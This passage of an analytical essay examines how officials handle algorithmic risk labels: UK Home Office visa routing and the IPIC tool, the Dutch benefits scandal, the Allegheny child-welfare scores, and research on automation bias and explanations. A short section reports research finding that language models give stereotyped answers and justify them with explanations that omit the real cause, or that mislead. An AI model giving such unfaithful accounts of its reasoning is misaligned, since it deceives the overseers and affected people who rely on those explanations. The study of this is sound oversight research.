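After the Home Office dropped the streaming tool in August 2020, staff sorted visit applications by hand. They looked for four things: recent travel to Britain or certain other countries, a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income, two years of steady work, and a stay of less than a month. An application with at least three was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The others went to a senior one. In November 2021 the Complexity Application Routing Solution automated much of this sorting. It also compares applications with risk profiles. When Neal and his inspectors examined the system in the winter of 2022–23, they received 41 profiles that sent matching applications to a senior officer.

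Unlike Canadian managers, British managers wanted officers to see this information. They argued that an officer who didn't know about the risks in certain applications wouldn't make an informed decision. Senior officers said they ignored the routing and decided on "the evidence in front of them". Inspectors sampled 100 applications and found no evidence in 81 that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they had taken the routing into account. The officers explained that this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it needed a record that an officer of the right grade had decided the case.

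None of this settles whether the routing influenced the officers, who may not have noticed its influence or may have been guarded with inspectors. One manager was more candid about the past: "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." The manager thought the new tool "doesn't influence the decision as much as it used to". This is one person's recollection, but it is quite different from what the minister had told Parliament about the streaming tool.

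An officer can often check a "complex" label against the form, which gives it an advantage over a "high-risk" label. Staff who entered the data had daily targets of 50 applications in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one admitted to "just looking for trigger words". Officers noticed the resulting mistakes and corrected them. One officer had "no faith" left in the tool's output, although inspectors found that it had routed 96 of their 100 sample cases correctly. But an officer who has confirmed that a trip costs less than a tenth of the applicant's income still doesn't know whether she will go home.

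The risk profiles varied in how much they helped officers know what to check. Home Office guidance gives an example in which people from a listed country who work for a particular employer have been submitting forged bank statements. An officer who knows this can check an applicant's bank statements. By contrast, one real profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain place. About 6 per cent of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. It didn't include anything for officers to check, and inspectors had trouble seeing how it would address the risk. Knowing the grounds for this profile doesn't help an officer tell which applicants will claim asylum.

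### What it cost to disagree in Croydon and Liverpool

Junior officers had a target of 40 to 50 decisions a day, or about nine to eleven minutes each, and senior officers had a target of 25. A junior officer who thought an application needed more scrutiny could pass it to a senior colleague, but it then didn't count towards the junior officer's target. In Liverpool, junior officers said they never heard whether they had been right to pass an application on. Applicants also tended to wait longer when officers re-routed their applications. Among applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022, 66 per cent of the 529 that officers re-routed took more than 15 working days, compared with about 7.5 per cent of those that stayed non-complex.

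Applicants who matched a risk profile faced a different disadvantage. Under the published policy, a specialist team would consider the checks that the profile called for before an officer decided the case. A manager told inspectors that, for one nationality, this had created too much work, so officers now decided first. They could refuse a visa without the checks, but if they wanted to grant it, the application went for checking. Croydon's old rule on Red files had the same bias towards refusal.

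Not verifying a bank statement makes some sense when the officer would refuse the applicant for another reason. But if the officer refused because the statement looked suspicious, a call to the bank might have removed the suspicion, and under this practice nobody made the call. Checks were clearly worth making in some cases. In one week at Croydon, the specialist team identified 80 to 100 forgeries in the applications that the tool had sent it.

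### A tool that asks for reasons only when officials say no

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) on people who are already in Britain. It recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials that mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the scheme that lets European Union citizens stay after Brexit. The tool uses records that include people's health, vulnerabilities and time in detention.

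Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The tool also gives them more time to change a rejection than to change an acceptance.

A written reason for a rejection can help managers learn where the tool's rules go wrong. But officials who accept a bad recommendation leave no explanation, so the record will contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Requiring a reason for both choices would fix this and make them equally laborious, although officials in a hurry might soon have a stock phrase for each. As with Croydon's Red files, the present rule is hardest on an official who suspects a mistake but can't say why. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with heavy targets from just approving recommendations. The design makes that a reasonable fear, but it isn't evidence of how often they do it.

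On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the 94-page complaint also covers a tool for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The Home Office used that tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. Privacy International claims that "design nudges" in the two tools encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that people have no way to verify or challenge how the tools use their data. It wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using the tools to process personal data.

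The Home Office has argued, as it did about the streaming tool, that disclosing details of IPIC would lead migrants to submit false information to get favourable recommendations. Privacy International replies that nobody could do this just by knowing which kinds of decision the tool makes recommendations about. That seems right, though the Home Office's argument would be stronger if applied to the detailed rules. Computer Weekly asked the department for comment on the complaint but printed no reply. The regulator was investigating, and the case page, Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), lists the complaint and its annexes but no ruling.

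### When it helps to keep officers in the dark

The Dutch official and the Canadian officer knew equally little about how the software worked, but the secrecy affected them differently. A Canadian officer with a full application and enough time can form an opinion independent of the software, so if the two agree, that is some evidence that the software is right. The Dutch official started with a high score and payments that were already suspended, without knowing what the score was based on. Someone in that position can't test the score and can easily end up looking for reasons to justify it.

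Hiding a risk label protects an officer's judgement only if the officer has other evidence to judge by. A hidden label can't influence a Canadian officer who has two minutes and a condensed spreadsheet, but the officer may have little to go on except a first impression. Showing a label without the reasons for it does the most damage when the officer has no other evidence, because only the label then distinguishes one applicant from another.

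Hiding a label also has drawbacks, even when the officer has good evidence. An officer who doesn't know about a flag can't weigh it together with what they learn in an interview, so somebody else has to. And officers who can't see how the software sorted a file can't correct its mistakes the way the British officers did.

The British managers who wanted officers to know about risks were therefore partly right, but officers need the information they can check. A note to verify a bank statement because forgeries have come from the applicant's employer is useful even without a high-risk label. Concern that applicants might game the system is a much stronger reason to keep such a note from the public than from the officer.

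The Dutch tax authorities could have tested their model by keeping its scores secret from the officials who reviewed applications. They could have mixed the high-scoring applications with others chosen at random, so that officials had no score to confirm, and kept paying families during the review. If 40 per cent of both groups had turned out to have a missing signature or a late payment, the authorities would have discovered that they were treating ordinary carelessness as a sign of fraud.

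## What reviewers do when they see a label

An officer who can't check a risk label may still feel in charge of the decision. Psychologists have studied this feeling since the 1970s, mostly with lotteries. Other researchers have studied how people respond to advice from algorithms, and a few of the people they studied were officials whose software turned out to be wrong.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

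In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant. She thought people carry over habits from games of skill, where choosing well and knowing the game help, to games of chance, where they don't.

Clark and Wohl (2021) describe Langer's best-known experiment, a lottery for office workers. Each ticket cost a dollar and was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people picked their own cards, and the experimenter gave cards to another 26. Just before the draw, everyone could sell their ticket back at a price they named. The people who had picked their tickets were more reluctant to sell. Langer concluded that they felt more likely to win, although every ticket had the same chance.

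A selling price is only indirect evidence of what people believe about their odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that someone may ask for more because they like the player on the card, or because they expect to feel worse about selling a winning ticket they picked themselves. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, expecting to confirm the effect, and mostly didn't find it. In one experiment, 794 people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and would win 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. Those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choice did make people more confident when it improved their odds.

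In the few cases where a pointless choice seemed to raise confidence, Klusowski and colleagues found that people already believed some options were luckier than others. Suppose 30 out of 100 people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, all 30 will take it and feel confident, but if someone hands out the tickets at random, only about 10 of them will get it. The choosers will be more confident on average, even though choosing hasn't changed what anybody believes.

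These results make it less likely that the power to override alone gives visa officers a false sense of control. A more plausible source is a mistaken belief about applicants. Suppose an officer believes that people who write careful cover letters go home, so he overrides the flags on their files and feels that he is correcting the software. If overstayers write equally careful letters, his overrides do no better than random ones. Unlike a gambler who trusts the middle ticket and then sees the draw, the officer seldom finds out what happened to the applicants.

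### A small say in the result

People seem to value having some control over an algorithm even when that control doesn't improve the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), cited in *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe users in such research as knowingly giving up accuracy to gain some control.

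Someone who does this knowingly isn't under an illusion, but the finding still affects how an agency should interpret its officers' acceptance of a tool. Officers may object to software that decides cases but accept the same software once they can override it. Their acceptance shows that they like having this power, but it is weak evidence of whether they can use it to correct mistakes.

### Whose illusion?

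Officers, their agency and the public can each be wrong about who controls a decision. An officer may believe that most of the labels they override are wrong. The agency may believe that its officers catch the software's mistakes, and the public may believe that somebody has checked the label before a refusal goes out. Even when an officer knows they are guessing, their managers may count every signature as a safeguard. Managers may also know that nobody checks the labels and let applicants think that somebody does.

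To test the officer's belief, researchers can ask people how well they think they did and compare the answers with the results. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment that did this on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned more for accurately predicting what criminal defendants would do if released before trial, and some also saw a risk assessment algorithm's prediction. Those who saw it still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did, and they couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been. Using the algorithm also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

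The participants weren't judges, so this is weak evidence about officials. The later study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues is better evidence. Most of those judges also did worse than their algorithm, though a tenth did better, but the study didn't test whether the judges knew which group they were in.

An agency's belief is harder to test than the public's, because somebody has to know which labels were wrong. Testing the public's belief may only require comparing what an agency tells applicants with what its officers did. Kémy Adé's lawyer was trying to make that comparison when he asked how an officer could have verified a description of robot-building that appeared nowhere in her application.

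A label may also change what officials care about. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many government decisions require officials to balance risk against other goals. If a score makes officials focus more on risk at the expense of those goals, they may predict risk more accurately without making better decisions. A visa officer who sees a Red label might give less weight to the applicant's dying sister, even though the label has nothing to do with her. The label would then weaken the officer's ability to weigh other goals against risk, which is the one kind of control that doesn't require checking the label.

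### Following too often and too seldom

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when the available evidence is against it. It can produce two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an officer passes a Green file that contains an obvious forgery. In an error of commission, a person acts on a mistaken flag despite contrary evidence, as when an officer refuses a Red applicant whose papers resolve the suspicion.

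People may also fail in the opposite way through algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed that researchers had mostly studied these two tendencies in different kinds of task. Studies of automation bias usually involved diagnosis, such as a pilot working out what is wrong with an aircraft, where somebody could in principle find the answer. Studies of algorithm aversion usually involved forecasts about people, such as which students will do well or which defendants will miss court, where every forecaster makes mistakes. Visa work includes both, since deciding whether a bank statement is forged is a diagnosis and deciding whether the applicant will go home is a forecast. Officers won't necessarily defer to the label on both.

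In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied more on the system when they were under time pressure or had complicated tasks, and less when they had to answer to others for their decisions. They also relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. Visa officers work under time pressure, and they rarely see the software's mistakes on refused applicants, so they have little opportunity to learn to distrust it in this way.

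An officer who has only the label can't show automation bias, because they have no contrary evidence to neglect. They might follow every Red rating and still be making the best use of the information they have.

Even when there is other evidence, automation bias is difficult to prove in a particular decision. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), proving it requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In hiring, that depends on which idea of fairness the reviewer should apply, and the accepted answer may change over time. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable proof. The same difficulty applies to a visa refusal, and there nobody learns whether the applicant would have gone home.

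### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would correct a system they knew might discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment.

The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up sets of numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. They were the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

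Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic model. Everyone with advice could see how much each characteristic counted. The researchers also warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead to discrimination.

The professionals followed the discriminatory models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with a fair model and turned into a preference for men with a generic one. The generic models also made them discriminate against Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

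Gaudeul and colleagues nonetheless describe the professionals as averse to algorithms. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it.

A system can therefore have a considerable effect even if people often override it. If people would otherwise choose each of two applicants half the time, and advice leads them to choose the recommended one 55 per cent of the time, it changes about 500 choices in every 10,000. When the advice always favours the same group, these changes add up, though any one professional may feel independent of the software.

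The result also qualifies an exception to premise 2 of the argument against the unverified override. The exception is that an officer who knows that a label rests on ethnicity can have a good reason to reject it, even if it predicts well. These professionals had that knowledge, and the models still influenced them. But the experiment rewarded them for choosing applicants who performed well, so some may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice for the money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for feedback on how decisions had turned out and for better guidance on when to override.

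### Following the advice one already agrees with

People may also follow an algorithm more readily when its advice fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They found no automation bias. In a second experiment they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

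The evidence about officials is less clear. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, they again found no automation bias, but also no selective adherence. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, at least for a while. American judges did show a pattern similar to selective adherence in real cases. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This was one reason the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced the ratings.

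A visa office couldn't detect selective adherence from override rates, because an officer who overrides Red ratings after checking employers' letters may do so just as often as one who overrides them to favour applicants from certain countries.

### The screeners who corrected a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 calls about possible abuse or neglect. Call workers decided whether to investigate each family, and from August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the children were to enter care or be the subject of another call. If the model gave a child a score of at least 18 for entering care, the software displayed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

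The scores changed which calls the workers sent for investigation. They sent 58 per cent of the calls whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory flag before the county introduced the tool, and 71 per cent afterwards. The share of all calls they sent stayed at around 45 per cent, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it could.

The county later discovered that some of the database queries behind the score had been returning zeros, so the workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. The researchers calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

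| Calls | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Calls with a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |

The last two rows show that workers investigated about twice as many of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated. If they had seen only the score and followed it blindly, they would have treated the calls in both rows alike. When a family should have had a mandatory flag, workers were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw, even if the score for entering care was more than 12 points too low.

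They did less well when the score was too high. They overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken mandatory flags, compared with 34 per cent of all mandatory flags. The measure of control introduced earlier is the override rate on mistaken flags minus the rate on correct ones. It would be about 0.10 if a tenth of the flags were mistaken, and 0.18 if half were. Both values are above zero but far below the 0.5 in the invented visa interview. Below the highest scores, the researchers saw no such clear correction of overestimates.

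This difference matters for the woman from Tunis, because a Red rating for someone who would go home is an overestimate. The call workers were much better at noticing danger that the score had missed than at noticing when it was too high. A serious allegation in a call may stand out even when the score is low, whereas a worker who doubts a high score has to be confident that nothing is wrong. But people don't always correct mistakes in this direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh and to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

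### How strong is the hotline evidence?

The 57 per cent figure doesn't show that workers blindly followed most of the mistaken flags. Many of the errors were small, so a family with a mistaken flag might still have had a fairly high correct score and been worth investigating.

"Mistaken" here also means different from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. The researchers therefore looked at whether social workers opened a case after visiting the families under investigation. Among families whose shown score was 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and for 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems, but the evidence covers only the families they chose to investigate, since nobody visited the rest.

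The fault didn't affect families at random, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. Some scores also changed because the county's records had changed. For example, the county might have identified a different adult as the suspected abuser by the time the researchers recalculated the score. If an investigation led to such a change, a family's recalculated score could be higher partly because a worker had decided to investigate, which would make the worker look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

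Even with these reservations, the study is strong evidence that officials don't inevitably defer to a score. The decisions were real, the workers were experienced, and they didn't know that anyone could later identify the mistakes. They overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, a requirement much like Croydon's rule on Red files.

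De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that following the tool widened racial disparities. Among families who should have had a mandatory flag, investigations rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. The rate didn't seem to vary with neighbourhood poverty.

### What the screeners had that a visa officer may lack

The tool gave the call workers a number without any explanation, so they couldn't see which inputs had produced it. They could still correct some of the fault's effects without knowing about the fault, because they had other information. A worker had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, including its history with the welfare services. If the tool had counted that history as zero, the true history was still on the worker's screen.

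De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access and the time to use it were important. They also suggest that an explanation, such as a list of the inputs, might have exposed the fault, or workers might have trusted it and stopped looking at the original records.

For a visa officer, the application form and bank statements resemble the county's records, and an interview or a call to an employer resembles the hotline call. With these, the officer may notice that the software has misread an income or attached someone else's refusal to the file. British officers made similar corrections when colleagues entered the wrong data into the routing tool.

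The record that would often help an officer most is much harder to get. A history of leaving Britain on time is evidence against a Red rating, but Home Office staff had to request departure records from another team through a spreadsheet. If officers could open that history as easily as the call workers opened a family's file, they could spot some mistaken ratings, provided their targets left them enough time to read it.

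None of this would help with a rating whose inputs are all correct. The Allegheny fault caused errors that someone could find by checking another database, but no database shows whether an applicant will go home. The study didn't directly test whether call workers could recognise when a family's correctly calculated score was still a bad forecast. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study faced that harder task, and only a minority did it well.

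The hotline study therefore doesn't refute premise 3, because the premise is about people who can't tell right labels from wrong ones, and the call workers partly could. But it does show that we can't assume an official is in that position just because the software is opaque. A visa officer may be able to correct a Red rating based on a misread bank statement, but not one based on a sound but uninformative statistic. An officer who sees only the colour won't know which kind of rating it is.

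The call workers also had the advantage of having learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they were used to forming an opinion from the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well. A similar worry has arisen about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Drawing on interviews with 14 specialists, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) report in *Signals in the Noise* that operators review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful. A visa office could look for the same decline by giving new and experienced officers some files without the rating and checking whether the new officers ask for the same evidence as the experienced ones.

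## Whether explanations and counter-evidence restore control

The Allegheny call workers corrected some of their software's mistakes without any explanation of its scores. When an official can't check a label, the usual remedy is still to explain it to them. Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation, and each lets the official check something different.

### Three ways to explain a Red rating

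Suppose the software that rated the woman from Tunis starts every applicant at 20 points, adds points for each risk factor and flags anyone who scores above 70. She scores 78.

A feature-importance list shows how much each fact contributed to the score. The applicant's list has 30 points for an earlier visa refusal, 16 for having been in her job for less than six months, and 12 for never having visited Britain. The officer can check all three. If the refusal belongs to another woman with the same name, the correct score is 48 and the flag is a mistake. But if the facts are right, the list doesn't help the officer judge whether she will go home, because it only explains the rating using facts that were already in the file.

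A list of the weight given to each fact is exact only for a simple formula. In a more complicated system, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp warn that an official may struggle to tell whether a heavy weight on "age" is a problem.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different label. With six months in her job, the woman would have scored 62 and avoided the flag. This shows the officer that the woman's flag depends on a small detail, but it doesn't show whether people with seven months in a job are more likely to go home than people with five. Counterfactuals are more revealing when they change something that shouldn't count, such as nationality. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite an experiment in which such counterfactuals helped a system's users detect bias.

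A confidence figure shows how uncertain the software's estimate is. For example, the software might estimate that between 28 and 32 per cent of people similar to an applicant overstay, or that anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent do. The officer has good reason to give the second estimate less weight. The first describes the group more precisely, but it doesn't help the officer know what that applicant plans to do. The agency also needs outcome data to check whether its confidence figures are accurate, and it has none for the people it refused.

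### More trust or better judgement

An explanation can make people more accurate without helping them spot an AI system's mistakes. If the system is right more often than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their results. Researchers therefore have to look at correct and wrong advice separately.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. People who also saw written explanations followed correct advice more often than the others (74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9) but rejected wrong advice about as often (37.7 per cent, compared with 40). Explanations raised overall accuracy a little, but even the group that saw the most information was right only 67 per cent of the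 time, less than the 75 per cent it would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI system's answer and then its explanation. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose. An officer affected in the same way would feel more in control of a decision without being better at making it.

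### An explanation that works as a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI system says that a maze has a way out. Someone who sees only that answer must trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, they can confirm the answer by tracing the path and checking that it crosses no walls. This can help even if the system is less accurate than the person. If the path does cross a wall, the system made a mistake, but the maze may still have an exit.

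Fok and Weld compared 29 experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. In 21 of those, people working with the AI failed to outperform both the AI alone and people alone, and in the other three they did just as well without the explanation. In the five experiments where people could verify the answer, they outperformed both. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were out, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also concede that their theory may seem self-evident.

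The theory helps show what explanations can do for a visa officer. The officer can verify "The bank has no account with this number" with one telephone call, so this explanation works like the path through the maze. No explanation can let the officer verify a forecast that the applicant will overstay. As Fok and Weld note about predictions of reoffending, factors that neither the person nor the AI can see also affect the outcome.

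They also suggest a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They predict that drawing the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, but drawing the shortest paths to all three would. Similarly, an officer who sees only the reasons for a Red rating has to guess how strong the reasons for a Green one would have been.

People may do better when they can consult the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

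The last column of this table shows the measure of control introduced earlier, which is the rejection rate for wrong advice minus the rejection rate for correct advice.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | None | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.10 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Of the advice | 74.6% | 37.7% | 0.12 |
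| Warren and colleagues | None | 72.8% | 64.5% | 0.37 |
| Warren and colleagues | Of the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% | 0.37 |
| Warren and colleagues | Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 67.9% | 0.39 |

The explanations made hardly any difference to this measure in either experiment. The gap between the experiments is much larger, but it has several possible causes. Asking for more research is easier than declaring the AI wrong, and every group in the second experiment had the documents. A document can also flatly contradict a verdict, while the car buyers' photographs and specifications don't settle what a fair price is.

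Explanations also made people read less. Among those given no explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups given one. Their judgement didn't noticeably suffer in this experiment, but an officer's could in a visa office if they read a fluent paragraph about the bank statements and never opened them.

### When a language model writes the explanation

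Arunkumar V (2026) observes in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that language models increasingly write the explanations people receive when a rule-based system turns down their request. Language models can also explain their own decisions, but the explanation doesn't necessarily describe what produced the decision.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. In one of its examples, the candidates for a nursing job are a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. Suppose a model selects the woman partly because of her sex, but its explanation includes only her skills. The explanation is incomplete, but a recruiter who checks it will find nothing false in it.

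*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research by Turpin and others, which found that models often gave answers that reflected stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, models' explanations help to predict how the models will behave. But about 7 per cent of the explanations from leading models misled every other model that used them to make predictions. If that rate held in a visa office, an officer with 25 Red files a day would read one or two such explanations a day. The study also gives some reason to doubt that models mainly use explanations to hide prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations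 were less reliable on education and occupation, but no less reliable on sex, race and age.

Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone verify the answer. Suppose a model flags an applicant because of her nationality, but its explanation cites a forged payslip. The officer can check the payslip, so the explanation is useful even though it gives the wrong reason for the flag. But the officer doesn't learn that nationality led to the flag, and the model may also flag the next applicant from that country, even if that person's payslip is genuine.

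### Looking for reasons to doubt the label

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp instead want designers to search for information that counts against a label and show it to the operator. Philosophers call such information a defeater and distinguish two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that the label is wrong, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the label is unreliable in this case. On the Vincennes, the timetable listing Flight 655 was a rebutting defeater. A message that nobody had reset the range of the identification system would have been an undercutting one.

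They take more precise definitions from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the applicant would overstay, *E* the flag and *D* the new information. *D* is a rebutting defeater if it makes *H* less likely both with the flag and without it:

P(*H* | *E*, *D*) < P(*H* | *E*) and P(*H* | *D*) < P(*H*)

*D* is an undercutting defeater if learning it reduces the degree to which the flag supports *H*. Kotzen's preferred measure of that support is:

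log [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)]

In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, 2 per cent would overstay, and the software flags 70 per cent of overstayers and 10 per cent of everyone else. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 7, and a flagged applicant has a 12.5 per cent risk of overstaying. Passing the interview is a rebutting defeater that lowers this risk to 2.3 per cent. If the officer hadn't seen the applicant's rating, passing would lower the risk from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

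If the officer learns that a database fault has led the software to flag 35 per cent of honest applicants from Tunis, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the risk to about 4 per cent. If the fault had led the software to flag everyone, the ratio would be 1 and the risk would return to 2 per cent, its level before the flag. This kind of evidence, called an undercutting defeater, can remove the support a flag provides, but it can't make the applicant look safer than she did before the flag.

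### Five sources of error

To decide which defeaters to build, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a machine might fail, how likely and serious each failure is, and what could prevent it. They identify five reasons a label might be wrong, ask what would alert the operator to each, and then apply the list to the Dutch benefits model.

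Every system makes mistakes, even on ordinary cases. Software that detects cats in video clips might report a cat based mainly on pixels that show grass. A map of those pixels would give a reviewer reason to doubt the answer, and barking detected by a separate program could be evidence against it. Dutch officials could have received a warning when the model's confidence was low, a list of the most important factors, and evidence in the family's favour. The authorities had introduced the system partly because criminals were registering Bulgarians at false Dutch addresses to claim benefits. An applicant who had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years was probably not part of that scheme.

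Conditions can change after designers build a system. The criminals changed methods once the scheme came to light, and many people who worked with the model knew this, but nobody updated the model. When Bulgarian nationality raised a score, the system could have shown the official a note that the old pattern might no longer hold. It could also give a more general warning when an application looks unlike those the model learned from. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite an experiment in which such warnings helped people make better decisions.

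A system may also lack a relevant fact. Some American systems estimate people's chances of finding work from their occupation, education, work history and county. Those inputs leave out a job seeker's new coding skills, or the sick relative whose care limits her to part-time work. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to gain control and influence algorithms* that designers can't anticipate every such fact. They retell Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that tries to save its spare battery from a time bomb by wheeling the battery out of the room on a wagon, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that designers should let people contest a system's decisions throughout its life, because objections reveal missing reasons. The Dutch authorities gave parents no chance to object when the model first selected them.

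Bias is the fourth source. Software can search for changes to legally protected characteristics that would reverse a label. If the system would have cleared a Dutch family had their nationality been different, the official would get a warning. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call this a rebutting defeater, but it fits the definition poorly because it provides no evidence that the family is honest. At most it undercuts the score, and only if nationality is a poor guide to fraud. They think it plausible that biased systems are generally less accurate. But where a protected characteristic does predict the outcome, the official can object that the label is unfair without having any evidence that it is wrong. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment had a similar warning, and biased advice still influenced them.

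The last source of defeaters is spurious correlation, as in software that claimed to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp know of no automatic check for this and recommend only consulting the scientific literature beforehand. Such a defeater counts against every label the system produces, so it is a reason not to buy the software but is of little use as a warning on an individual file.

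### Acting on a warning

A warning helps only if the officer can act on it. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) argue that operators can contest a system's output only if they have access to the relevant reasons and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. They call this operator contestability. Defeaters can supply the reasons, but they don't change the Croydon rule that an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a Red application, or relieve the fatigue of an officer on the seventieth Green file of the day.

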